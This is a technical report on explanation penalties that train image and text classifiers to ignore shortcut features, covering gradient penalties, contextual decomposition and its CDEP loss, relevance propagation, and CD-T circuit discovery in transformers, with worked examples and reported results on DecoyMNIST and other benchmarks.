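# Explanation penalties built on contextual decomposition, relevance propagation and influence functions

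## How a training loss can tell a network what to ignore

An explanation penalty is an extra term in a neural network's loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. An ordinary loss measures only how far the network's predictions are from the correct labels. An explanation penalty measures how much each prediction relies on parts of the input that someone has marked as irrelevant, and it increases the loss accordingly. Researchers have developed such penalties mostly for image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, and mostly to keep them from relying on shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in real use.

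Chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic are a well-documented case. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, recount that most of the large public collections of COVID-19 images held few or no X-rays of healthy people or of patients with other diseases, so researchers added images from other hospitals. Each diagnosis then came from a different set of hospitals, and anything that distinguished the hospitals, such as letters and marks printed beside the lungs, also predicted the diagnosis. In one study that Bassi and colleagues cite, researchers removed the lungs from every image and could still accurately identify which collection it came from. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that their classifiers lost half of their predictive performance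 on radiographs from hospitals outside the training data.

Ordinary training does nothing to discourage a network from using shortcuts. The network receives images and labels, but no statement of what defines a class. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, adds that a shortcut is often easier to learn, or less noisy, than the feature people had in mind. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. In the survey's running example, a classifier separates waterbirds from landbirds. The water behind the bird is a shortcut if the aim is to classify by anatomy, but it is the proper evidence if the aim is to classify by habitat. Labels alone cannot settle which aim is meant, so the network needs that information from another source.

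### Masks, attributions and the general objective

An explanation penalty takes that information from a mask, which marks the features to ignore in a given example. For an image, the mask is a grid of the same size with a 1 at every pixel to ignore and a 0 everywhere else. Some papers use the opposite convention, with 1 over the object of interest. People can draw masks by hand or generate them with a segmentation network, which outlines objects automatically. If the mark to ignore is easy to recognize, a short program can generate the masks.

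The mask needs something to act on, and that is an attribution: a score for how much an input feature, or group of features, contributed to an output. Methods for computing attributions began as tools for inspecting finished networks. An explanation penalty computes them during training and puts them in the loss. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, write the general objective in a form equivalent to

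$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n),\,y_n\big)+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{expl}}\big(a_\theta(x_n),\,t_n\big)\Big].$$

The input $x_n$ is the $n$-th of $N$ training inputs, and $y_n$ is its label. All the network's adjustable weights are written $\theta$, the weights we want training to find are $\hat\theta$, and the predicted class probabilities are $f_\theta(x_n)$. The prediction loss $\ell$ is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the second term, $a_\theta(x_n)$ contains the attributions, $t_n$ contains the attributions the user wants, and $\ell_{\text{expl}}$ measures the distance between them.

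When the only instruction is to ignore certain features, the target attribution is zero for those features and the others have no target. The explanation loss becomes $\|m_n\odot a_\theta(x_n)\|^2$, the sum of the squared attributions inside the mask, where $m_n$ is the mask and $\odot$ is feature-by-feature multiplication. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the common pattern in the field.

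The number $\lambda\ge 0$ sets the weight of the explanation loss relative to the prediction loss. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary training. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024) instead weights the prediction loss by $1-P$ and the explanation loss by $P$, with $P$ between 0 and 1. Dividing by $1-P$ shows that this is the same objective with $\lambda=P/(1-P)$.

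### The gradient penalty

The point of departure for the methods in this report is the penalty that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built from input gradients. The literature calls it RRR, after the title. An input gradient collects the derivatives of an output with respect to each input feature, and it makes a natural attribution because of what it predicts about small changes. Let $s(x)$ be some output of the network, and change only the masked features, each by a small amount $\delta_d$. To first order,

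$$s(x+m\odot\delta)\approx s(x)+\sum_d m_d\,\delta_d\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_d}.$$

A network that ignores the masked features must keep $s$ constant for every choice of $\delta$, which requires every derivative inside the mask to be zero. Squaring those derivatives, so that positive and negative ones cannot cancel, and adding them up gives a penalty. For $s$, Ross and colleagues took the sum of the log probabilities of all $K$ classes. Their full loss is

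$$L=-\sum_{n}\sum_{k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(m_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2,$$

where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is cross-entropy and the second is the gradient penalty. The third is weight decay, a standard device that keeps the weights small and the network's output smooth.

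Log probabilities suit this penalty better than probabilities because their gradients need not vanish when the network is confident. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each class, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Once the network is confident, the derivatives of the probabilities approach zero, even if the logits still depend heavily on a masked pixel. For the summed log probabilities, the chain rule gives $\sum_k(1-K\hat y_k)\,\partial z_k/\partial x_d$, whose coefficients stay large when one class has nearly all the probability. Ross and colleagues report that log probabilities worked best in practice. They also chose to shrink gradients in irrelevant places and leave the relevant ones alone, since nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

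The penalty worked on their toy dataset of 5 × 5 color images, where two rules separated the classes equally well: whether the four corner pixels matched, and whether three pixels in the top row all differed. Networks consistently learned the corner rule, but when penalized with masks marking the corners, they learned the top-row rule instead. This required masks for roughly a thousand images, 5% of the data, or for only 50 if every training batch included some images with masks.

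$\lambda_1$ is hard to set by the usual method of trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out validation data. Validation data drawn from the same source as the training data contain the same shortcut, so networks that use it score higher. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the cross-entropy and the penalty are of similar size. In their test, an error of a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger value reduced the network to guessing.

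### Why one hidden unit is enough to show the trouble

Take a network with two inputs and a single hidden unit, $s(x)=v\,\varphi(z)$ with $z=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$. Here $w_1$, $w_2$, $v$ and $b$ are trainable, $\varphi$ is a nonlinear activation function, $x_1$ is the legitimate feature and $x_2$ the shortcut. A forward pass computes $z$ and then $s$. A backward pass applies the chain rule from the output to the input and yields $\partial s/\partial x_2=v\,w_2\,\varphi'(z)$. The penalty is the square of that, $R=\big(v\,w_2\,\varphi'(z)\big)^2$, and to reduce it, training needs its derivative with respect to the weights. For $w_2$ this is

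$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial w_2}=2v^2w_2\,\varphi'(z)\,\big[\varphi'(z)+w_2x_2\,\varphi''(z)\big].$$

The second derivative $\varphi''$ appears because $R$ already contains a first derivative. In a deep network, the software must record the whole first backward pass and then differentiate through it, which is called double backpropagation. The name goes back to a 1992 paper by Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun, who penalized the entire input gradient to improve generalization, equivalent to using a mask of all ones. Rieger and colleagues object that the procedure takes a lot of computation and requires every component of the network to be twice differentiable. The second objection matters less in practice. Ross and colleagues successfully trained networks with the common ReLU activation, $\varphi(z)=\max(0,z)$, which has a kink at zero and a second derivative of zero everywhere else.

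ReLU does expose a deeper weakness, though, because the gradient is accurate only in an infinitesimal neighborhood of the training example. With $v=1$, $w_1=1$, $w_2=2$ and $b=-1$, a training example with $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=0$ gives $z=-0.5$, so the unit is off and $\partial s/\partial x_2$ is exactly zero. The penalty and its derivative with respect to every weight are also zero, so this example does nothing to change $w_2$. If the shortcut $x_2$ then rises to 1, $z$ becomes 1.5, the unit switches on, and the output goes from 0 to 1.5.

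Heo and colleagues turned this observation into a general criticism. They analyzed a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions, whose derivative with respect to the shortcut was constrained to be zero at every training point. The fitted function still changed at least in proportion to how far the shortcut moved from its training value, unless the model was strongly biased toward smooth functions before fitting. A small neural network on two-dimensional data behaved the same way. Its decision boundary ran parallel to the shortcut's axis at the training points but curved between them, and only heavy weight decay straightened it.

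Smoothing also weakens the network's response to the features it should use. On a digit task, Heo and colleagues measured the ratio of the gradient inside the mask to the gradient outside it. The ratio was 0.26 for the gradient penalty and 0.05 for a method that trains against a range of changes to the masked pixels. Yet the gradient penalty had a far smaller absolute gradient inside the mask, 0.0023 against 6.7, apparently partly because it reduced the network's gradients everywhere.

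### What the other penalties put in place of the gradient

During the forward pass, contextual decomposition (CD) splits each layer's activations into a part credited to a chosen group of features and a remainder. CDEP, the penalty of Rieger and colleagues, acts on the part credited to the group. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes an output score back through the layers, dividing it among the inputs according to their contributions. The ISNet classifier is trained with a penalty on the share assigned to the image background. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if a training example were reweighted or altered. The "right for better reasons" (RBR) penalty multiplies a score of this type by the input gradient.

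These methods, which papers sometimes group as alternatives to gradients, are alternatives only in that none of them penalizes the raw input gradient. RBR still contains that gradient as a factor. LRP can be defined without derivatives, as Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) stress in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, but it still runs from output to input. The Faster ISNet paper computes it with a standard gradient routine, changing the rule at each ReLU and multiplying the result by the input. A penalty on LRP scores therefore requires differentiating through a backward pass, as RRR does. Only contextual decomposition computes its explanation without a backward pass, and it then needs a single ordinary one to update the weights.

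### How to tell whether the network has dropped the shortcut

Accuracy on ordinary held-out data can't show whether a network ignores a shortcut, because those data contain the shortcut too. Researchers who plant an artificial shortcut can test this, because they control it at test time. Bassi and colleagues use three versions of the same test images. The first keeps the shortcut as it was in training, the second removes it, and the third, called a deceiving test set, pairs it with the wrong class.

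In one of their experiments, networks were trained to recognize three dog breeds from images in which a square, triangle or circle in the background indicated the breed. An unpenalized network classified 192 of 201 test images correctly with the shapes in place, 89 without them and 10 when the shapes indicated the wrong breed. Random guessing would get about 67 right, so a score of 10 means that the network relied on the shapes and made little use of the dogs. For handwritten digits with white background pixels that indicated the digit, the Faster ISNet paper reports accuracies of 100%, 65.4% and 12.4% for an unpenalized network on the same three tests.

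A network that ignores the shortcut scores the same on all three. Those scores can all be low, however, so these researchers also train a reference network on data that never contained the shortcut, to show what accuracy was attainable. Other researchers randomize the shortcut instead of removing it, so that the images still look like the training images but the shortcut carries no information about the class.

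The explanation itself is a poor measure of success, because training has optimized it directly. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested how far a network's attributions can differ from what it relies on. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted a shortcut, which was a colored corner square, a telltale background or a tint over the whole image. They then tested networks with the shortcut randomized, on the clothing alone and on the shortcut alone. Objectives that constrained the attributions shifted up to 14 percentage points of attribution onto the clothing, on average, but raised accuracy under a randomized shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with the background masked out raised it by up to 4.8 points. The attributions in their training loss were plain input gradients, so the result counts most directly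 against penalties of the RRR type and leaves open whether a different explanation would do better.

### DecoyMNIST

DecoyMNIST, a dataset with an artificial shortcut, recurs throughout this literature. Ross and colleagues built it from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each a grayscale image of 28 × 28 pixels. They added a gray patch of 4 × 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the patch's shade encodes the digit $y$ as $255-25y$, from white for a zero to nearly black for a nine. In the test images, the shade is random, so it sometimes matches the digit by chance. The original test set is therefore randomized rather than deceiving. The mask is easy to produce because it covers only the patch.

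A small network that reached 96% test accuracy on plain MNIST scored 99.6% on the DecoyMNIST training images but 55% on the test images. Adding the gradient penalty (RRR) restored test accuracy to the plain MNIST level. Rieger and colleagues repeated the comparison with a convolutional network over thirty runs and measured 60.1% accuracy without a penalty and 99.0% with RRR.

Those numbers leave little room for a better method to show an improvement. The patch sits only in the corners and never overlaps the digit, which makes it about the easiest shortcut to mask. Several authors have altered the design, so scores from different papers are often not comparable. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) puts a patch in all four corners and reports that feedback on only 0.4% of the training images brought accuracy within 1.7 percentage points of the accuracy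 without decoys. Heo and colleagues made a much larger change, using a decoy that fills half the image, swaps sides with the digit at random, and always indicates a wrong digit at test time. On that version, an unpenalized network scored 15.1% and one trained with the gradient penalty scored 72.5%.

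## Contextual decomposition of a network's output in one forward pass

A gradient misses the effect of a hidden unit that is off at the training example. Contextual decomposition (CD) can capture this effect because it follows the features' actual values through the network.

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced CD for LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time. Murdoch and colleagues wanted scores for whole phrases, because "not bad" has an effect that neither word has alone. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extended the method to convolutional networks, and Rieger and colleagues later built a training loss on the extended version.

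### Two streams with a fixed sum

Take a group of features $S$, such as the pixels of a patch. CD starts from two copies of the input. In the first, $\beta_0$, the features in $S$ keep their values and all others are zero. In the second, $\gamma_0$, it is the other way round, so the two copies add up to the input. Each layer $g_i$ then turns the pair into a new pair that must satisfy

$$\beta_i+\gamma_i=g_i(\beta_{i-1}+\gamma_{i-1}),$$

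which means that the two streams always add up to the true activation. The value of $\beta$ at the logits is the score of the group, written $\beta(S)$ below, with one number per class. The other stream holds everything else, including whatever $S$ and the remaining features do jointly.

Any $\beta_i$ satisfies this condition as long as $\gamma_i$ makes up the difference, so the method needs a rule for each type of layer to determine the split.

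A linear or convolutional layer multiplies its input by weights $W$ and adds a bias $b$. The weights can act on each stream separately, but the bias belongs to neither. Singh and colleagues divide it in proportion to the absolute size of the two contributions, $p=W\beta_{i-1}$ and $q=W\gamma_{i-1}$:

$$\beta_i=p+\frac{|p|}{|p|+|q|}\,b,\qquad \gamma_i=q+\frac{|q|}{|p|+|q|}\,b.$$

The bias is divided separately for each activation in the layer. If the contribution from $S$ to an activation is three times as large as the other contribution, $S$ gets three quarters of that activation's bias.

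A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest activation in each small neighborhood. CD finds the position that wins in the full network, where the streams are added together, and copies both streams from that position. For the ReLU, Singh and colleagues pass $\beta$ through the function by itself and give $\gamma$ what remains:

$$\beta_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}),\qquad \gamma_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}+\gamma_{i-1})-\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}).$$

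With these rules, $\gamma$ can influence $\beta$ only through the division of the bias and the choice of position in max-pooling. In a ReLU network with neither biases nor max-pooling, $\beta(S)$ is therefore exactly the output the network would give if every feature outside $S$ were zero. Singh and colleagues call this simpler zeroing procedure build-up, and they compared it with CD on an image network that has both biases and max-pooling. The two methods were similar in the early layers and diverged in later ones. Computing a CD score takes about as much computation as an ordinary forward pass.

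### One ReLU, split in two ways

The original LSTM method splits a nonlinearity differently. Suppose that the two parts of a unit's input arrive one after the other. The first gets credit for the output it produces alone, and the second for the change it then makes. Since neither part has a claim to come first, Murdoch and colleagues average over the possible orders. For two parts and a ReLU, the share of $\beta$ is

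$$L(\beta)=\tfrac12\Big[\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)-\mathrm{ReLU}(0)\big)+\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta+\gamma)-\mathrm{ReLU}(\gamma)\big)\Big].$$

A single unit shows how much this choice matters. Let $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ at $x=(1,2)$. The ReLU's input is $-1$, so $h$ and its derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are all 0.

With $\beta$ first, the score of feature 1 is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1)=1$, because that feature would have switched the unit on by itself. The score of feature 2 is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2)=0$. For the pair, $\beta$ is the whole input of $-1$ and the score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1)=0$. The interaction between two separate groups $A$ and $B$ is the part of their joint score that their separate scores leave unexplained:

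$$I(A,B)=\beta(A\cup B)-\beta(A)-\beta(B).$$

Here it is $0-1-0=-1$: the second feature cancels what the first would have done.

Under the averaging rule, feature 1 scores $\tfrac12[(1-0)+(0-0)]=\tfrac12$ and feature 2 scores $\tfrac12[(0-0)+(0-1)]=-\tfrac12$. The pair again scores 0, so the interaction vanishes.

| | $\beta$ through the ReLU first | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Score of feature 1 | 1 | ½ |
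| Score of feature 2 | 0 | −½ |
| Score of the pair | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | −1 | 0 |

That zero would appear with any numbers. Averaging treats the two streams alike, so a group and its complement always receive shares that add up to the unit's output. The bias and max-pooling rules are symmetric too. In a feedforward network built from these layers, the decomposition would therefore never detect an interaction between a group and everything outside it, however strongly the two depended on each other.

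Two groups that don't cover the whole input can interact under averaging, and the rules may then disagree in the opposite direction. For $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-x_3)$ at $(1,1,1.5)$, the $\beta$-first rule gives features 1 and 2 scores of 1 each and 2 together, so there is no interaction. Averaging gives them 0.75 each and 1.25 together, an interaction of $-0.25$.

Both rules have drawbacks. In the first example, feature 2 turned the unit off, yet the $\beta$-first rule gives it an individual score of zero. If feature 2 were a shortcut that worked only by suppressing this unit, only the interaction would show it. Averaging gives feature 2 a negative score but removes the interaction.

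Singh and colleagues started with averaging, as Fréderic Godin and colleagues did independently in the same year. Singh's group dropped it because, on a deep network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it produced enormous scores in parts of the image that should have had no influence. Passing $\beta$ through first stopped this, and sharing the bias made the heat maps less noisy. The group judged both changes by looking at the maps, and neither made much difference on their smaller networks for digits and movie reviews.

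### Gates in an LSTM

An LSTM has a further source of interactions, which is multiplication. It carries a memory, the cell state $c_t$, from word to word and updates it by

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t.$$

The vector $g_t$ is candidate content for the memory. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it to write, and the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory to keep. All three depend on the current word and the network's previous state, so an earlier "not" can change how much of a later "bad" enters the memory.

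Murdoch and colleagues first use averaging to write each gate as a sum of contributions. For the input gate this gives $i=i^S+i^R+i^b$, with one part from the chosen phrase, one from the rest of the text and one from the bias. The candidate content splits in the same way. Multiplying out the product $i\odot g$ produces a set of terms, and the phrase receives

$$\beta^u=(i^S+i^b)\odot(g^S+g^b)-i^b\odot g^b.$$

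Any term with a factor from the rest of the text goes to $\gamma$, and so does the product of the two biases. The forget gate works similarly, so the $\beta$ part of the old memory stays in $\beta$ to the extent that the phrase and the bias kept the gate open. These cross-terms let an LSTM show interactions between a phrase and its surroundings, even though averaging removes interactions at each nonlinearity.

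The last step is $h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$, where $o_t$ is the output gate. Murdoch and colleagues split the tanh by averaging but multiply both streams by the whole output gate, because splitting the gate too did not improve their results. A phrase's score therefore depends partly on the other words, although the aim was to isolate the phrase's own contribution. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) describes the split as an approximation because the contributions combine nonlinearly, so no such division can compute a word's exact effect. It also identifies the division of credit between a phrase and its interactions as a separate source of error.

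### Conventions that change the scores

The bias rule alone can stop scores from adding up to the output, even where the network is linear. For example, $z=x_1+x_2-x_3+3$ equals 4 at $(1,1,1)$. For feature 1, the other two contributions cancel, so it receives the entire bias and scores $1+3=4$. Feature 2 scores 4 for the same reason. Feature 3 contributes $-1$ against 2 from the others, so it receives a third of the bias and scores $-1+1=0$. The three scores sum to 8, twice the actual output.

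The same rule gives features 1 and 2 a joint score of 4, and therefore an interaction of $4-4-4=-4$, in a function that contains no interaction. An interaction score can therefore come from the rule as well as from the network. The fraction is also undefined when both contributions are zero, so software needs a convention for that case. In the LSTM version, Murdoch and colleagues handle biases differently again, averaging only over the orders in which the bias comes first, because this worked better.

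A less visible convention is the starting split, which gives absent features the value zero. Under the rules for convolutional networks, a group whose features are all zero scores zero, because nothing enters the $\beta$ stream at any layer. Which pixels are zero depends on how the user scales the images. Black pixels are zero on a scale from 0 to 1, while mid-gray pixels are zero if the user subtracts the average brightness. Adjusting the first layer's bias can compensate for this shift and leave the network's predictions unchanged, but the CD scores will generally change.

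Only the whole input has a guaranteed score, which equals the logit. In general, a patch's score is not the sum of its pixels' scores, so CD has to compute it directly. This is an advantage for a single patch, which needs only one pass. A full map takes more passes, and *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) counts one per word for a text. The surrounding words also affect how much credit a phrase receives. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2020) treats removing this dependence as the central difficulty in explaining phrases, and proposes a variant that combines CD with sampling.

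### Building a hierarchy of groups

An image has too many possible groups of pixels for anyone to inspect them all, so Singh and colleagues use CD to choose which ones to show. Their procedure, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), scores each feature separately and selects those with scores near the top. It then forms larger candidates by adding a neighboring word or pixel to each selected group, and ranks them by how much the addition raises the group's score. Repeating this step produces a tree that runs from single features to the whole input. The ranking subtracts the old group's score but not the added feature's own score, so it measures the gain from the addition, not the interaction in the strict sense defined above.

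In the tree for one movie review that an LSTM misclassified, a positive phrase about the cast and a longer negative phrase about the film were both scored correctly, and the error appeared only where the two joined. In a photograph of a hockey player, an ImageNet network separated the class "puck" from its nearest competitors only after the patch on the puck had merged with the patch on the player's skates. Skates often appear with pucks in photographs, so this is the kind of shortcut that explanation penalties target. A map of single-pixel scores could have missed it because the evidence was in a combination of patches.

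### Evidence that the scores are faithful

Murdoch and colleagues originally tested CD on sentiment. They trained an LSTM on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of movie reviews in which people have labeled the phrases as well as the whole reviews. They then compared CD's word scores for the LSTM with the coefficients of a logistic regression, which gives each word a fixed weight. The correlation was 0.76 for CD and 0.72 for integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. No other method exceeded 0.51. On Yelp reviews, CD reached 0.52, slightly behind an older LSTM method at 0.56.

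CD's advantage was clearer on phrases. Murdoch and colleagues collected reviews in which a long passage had the opposite sentiment to the review as a whole, and measured how well each method's scores separated positive passages from negative ones. CD scored 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the gradient multiplied by the input and 0.33 for integrated gradients. CD's interaction scores also distinguished negations that make a phrase positive, such as "isn't a bad film", from those that make it negative. Only one other method in the comparison could produce interaction scores. It leaves out words and records the change, and it often confused the two kinds of negation.

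These comparisons, whether with human labels or with a simpler model, assume that the LSTM reads reviews as people do. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, stress the difference between an explanation that seems plausible to a researcher and one that matches what the model does. This difference is crucial for explanation penalties because they are meant for networks that have learned something people did not intend.

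*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports a test with a known answer, in which LSTMs add two numbers and each number's score should track its value. Contextual decomposition passed with a correlation of almost one, but so did three other methods, including the gradient multiplied by the input. The test is easy to pass because a network can add numbers without regard to their order.

Jumelet and Zuidema set a stricter test for interaction scores. They trained small networks to perfect accuracy on artificial languages, which required the networks to learn the grammar, and checked whether each method assigned high interactions to symbols that the grammar links. Results varied widely between methods, and success on the small languages did not reliably carry over to a large language model. They left out the methods based on CD because those methods allow only contiguous groups to interact,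 a restriction that comes from their focus on phrases and neighboring pixels. CD's layer rules for convolutional networks work for any mask, but its interaction scores still have not been tested in this way.

The direct evidence is weaker for images. Singh and colleagues showed eleven graduate students explanations from two networks, one with some of its weights scrambled, and asked which network was more accurate. On movie reviews, only CD and ACD helped the students do better than guessing. On ImageNet, only ACD did, and its lead over the other methods was not statistically significant, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.15.

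In another test, Singh and colleagues altered digit images slightly to fool the network. The order in which ACD added pixels stayed similar, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.76 across five kinds of attack. When they replaced CD with occlusion, which blanks out a group of pixels and measures how far the prediction drops, the correlations were 0.13 to 0.26. They consider this stability an advantage of CD. But the attacks changed the network's prediction, so a faithful explanation should also have changed in some part.

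### Transformers

Most current language models are transformers, whose characteristic component is the attention head. At each position in a text, a head compares a query vector with the key vectors of other positions, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and adds up the positions' value vectors using those weights. Jin and colleagues had already included BERT, an early transformer, in their experiments. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, set out a full set of rules, which they call CD-T. Queries, keys and values come from linear layers, so the bias-sharing rule covers them. For the head itself, with $d_k$ the length of a key vector, the $\beta$ stream is

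$$\beta_{\text{att}}=\frac{\beta_{\text{key}}^\top\beta_{\text{query}}}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \beta_{\text{probs}}=\mathrm{softmax}(\beta_{\text{att}}),\qquad \beta_z=\beta_{\text{probs}}\,\beta_{\text{value}},$$

and $\gamma$ again receives the remainder at each step. Products that mix the two streams go to $\gamma$, as in the LSTM, and the softmax takes $\beta$ first, as in the convolutional version. The softmax fits this rule less well than the ReLU does. The ReLU of zero is zero, but a softmax whose inputs are all zero gives every position equal weight. A group that has no effect on where a head attends therefore still receives a uniform set of attention weights.

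Hsu and colleagues also add a numerical fix. Over many layers, the two streams can grow large with opposite signs, so where their signs differ, the software sets one to zero and the other to the sum of both. This preserves the total but overrides the split that the rules produced. One decomposition takes about as much computation as a forward pass and less than three times the memory.

Hsu and colleagues use the decomposition to find circuits, small sets of components that carry out a particular task inside a model, rather than to score input words. The $\beta$ stream starts at an attention head, as the difference between the head's activation and its average over a reference set of texts. The algorithm finds the heads that most affect the output, then the heads that most affect those, and so on backward through the model.

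On three tasks where researchers had traced circuits by hand, CD-T ranked the heads in those circuits above the others with an average ROC AUC of 97%, where 50% is chance. It took seconds, while ACDC, an established search method, often took hours. However, the hand-traced circuits reproduced the models' behavior better than CD-T circuits of the same size. Hsu and colleagues also point out that their relevance score ignores sign because it divides the size of $\beta$ by the size of $\gamma$, so a head that works against the correct answer can rank as high as one that supports it.

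Two groups tested CD-T in 2026, again on components inside language models rather than input features. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) wrote their own implementation and ran it on one of the same three tasks, in which GPT-2 must identify who receives an object in a sentence about two people. The circuit that CD-T found reproduced the model's behavior well, scoring 0.89 and 1.00 on two measures where 1 is perfect. But its fifteen highest-ranked components included none of the fifteen attention heads that Seth and colleagues used to represent the hand-traced circuit.

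Differences in setup explain part of the conflict with the 97% figure. Hsu and colleagues ranked only attention heads, whereas Seth and colleagues ranked them together with the feed-forward layers between them, which took twelve of the fifteen places. The reference sets also differed. Hsu and colleagues counted 26 heads as the hand-traced circuit for this task, so the three remaining heads may still belong to it. The test used a single random seed, so the result needs repeating.

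Seth and colleagues then used the scores to decide which 30% of a Llama model to remove. The pruned model kept 50% of its original accuracy on yes-or-no questions, no better than the 52% kept after random removal. The best conventional criterion lost no accuracy. They found that faithful circuits tended to be poor guides to pruning in this experiment, whichever method was used, so the failure reflects pruning by circuit more than CD-T itself.

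In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) adapted CD-T to ordinary text and replaced the size ratio with a signed score, which is positive when a head's contribution favors the correct label over the others. In a Llama model with 512 heads, the method selected about 63 as the circuit for judging sentiment in Indonesian. Replacing those heads' activations with their averages cut accuracy by 53%, compared with 14% for the same number of random heads outside the circuit. In a larger Llama model, the figures were 54% and 4%.

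The ranking clearly carries information about which heads matter, but the sign is less dependable. Nur'aini and colleagues also disabled the heads with negative scores, which should have helped the model or at least done little harm. Accuracy fell by only 4% in the smaller model but by 31% in the larger one, so heads scored as opposing the correct answer were helping to produce it.

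## Penalizing contextual decomposition scores, for features and for interactions

Contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP) puts the CD score of a feature group into the training loss. Rieger and colleagues present it as the first method that can penalize interactions as well as features. Their experiments show that it can reduce a network's reliance on features, but they provide much less evidence for interactions.

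### The loss, step by step

For each training example $x_i$, the user supplies one or more feature groups $S$ and a target $t_{i,S}$ for each group. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the group might be the pixels of a colored patch, with a target of zero. Training runs the network as usual to obtain the cross-entropy. It then runs CD once for each group to obtain the streams $\beta$ and $\gamma$ at the logits. A softmax converts these into a score $\tilde\beta$ between 0 and 1 for each class, and the penalty is the L1 distance between score and target, which means the sum of the absolute differences:

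$$L=-\sum_i\sum_c y_{i,c}\log f_\theta(x_i)_c+\lambda\sum_i\sum_S\big\|\tilde\beta(x_{i,S})-t_{i,S}\big\|_1.$$

Both terms come from forward passes, so one ordinary backward pass updates the weights. Rieger and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10,000 and kept each fixed during training. They expect that setting $\lambda$ in proportion to the prediction loss would make training more stable. Ross and colleagues gave similar advice for the gradient penalty.

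The softmax step needs care. If the softmax ran over the classes, its outputs would always add up to 1. Their L1 distance from a target of all zeros would then be 1 for every possible network, and the penalty would have no effect. But Rieger and colleagues apply the softmax to the output of CD, which they define as the pair of streams. For class $k$, this gives

$$\tilde\beta_k=\frac{e^{\beta_k}}{e^{\beta_k}+e^{\gamma_k}}.$$

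This version does respond to the weights, but its minimum is not at zero importance. For a class with a logit of 4, the score is 0.018 if the patch contributes nothing ($\beta=0$, $\gamma=4$) and 0.5 if it supplies half the logit. If the patch counts against the class, with $\beta=-2$ and $\gamma=6$, the score drops to 0.0003, so the penalty is slightly lower for this patch than for one that contributes nothing.

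For a class with a logit of −4, an ignored patch scores 0.98, close to the maximum. The network could lower that score without changing any predictions by raising all its logits by the same amount through $\gamma$. A low penalty is therefore weak evidence that the network has dropped the shortcut.

### The mask enters before the explanation

Changing the mask in CDEP requires a new calculation because the mask determines the starting split between the two streams, whereas in the gradient penalty (RRR) the mask only selects entries from a gradient that was computed without it.

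Contextual decomposition gives a patch a single score for the combined effect of its pixels. RRR instead sums the squared sensitivity to each pixel, which is a poor measure of the patch's overall effect. However, each additional group of features requires another decomposition.

Merging several irrelevant marks into one group can save time, but their contributions may then cancel. If one mark adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, the merged group can score zero while the network still relies on both. An image with only one of the marks would reveal that reliance.

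The split also leaves some shortcuts unpenalized. A shortcut $x_2$ that only suppresses a unit, as in $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, has a CD score of zero, so a penalty on that score has no effect on it. At $x=(2,1)$, the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is −1, which RRR would penalize.

Conversely, CDEP can detect a dependence that RRR misses. For example, let $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2-1)$ at $x=(-2,1)$. The ReLU's input is −1, so its gradient is zero and RRR has nothing to penalize. CD gives the shortcut $x_2$ its contribution of 2 plus half of the bias of −1, for a score of 1.5, so CDEP can reduce the weight on $x_2$.

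### Digits with a patch, and digits with a color

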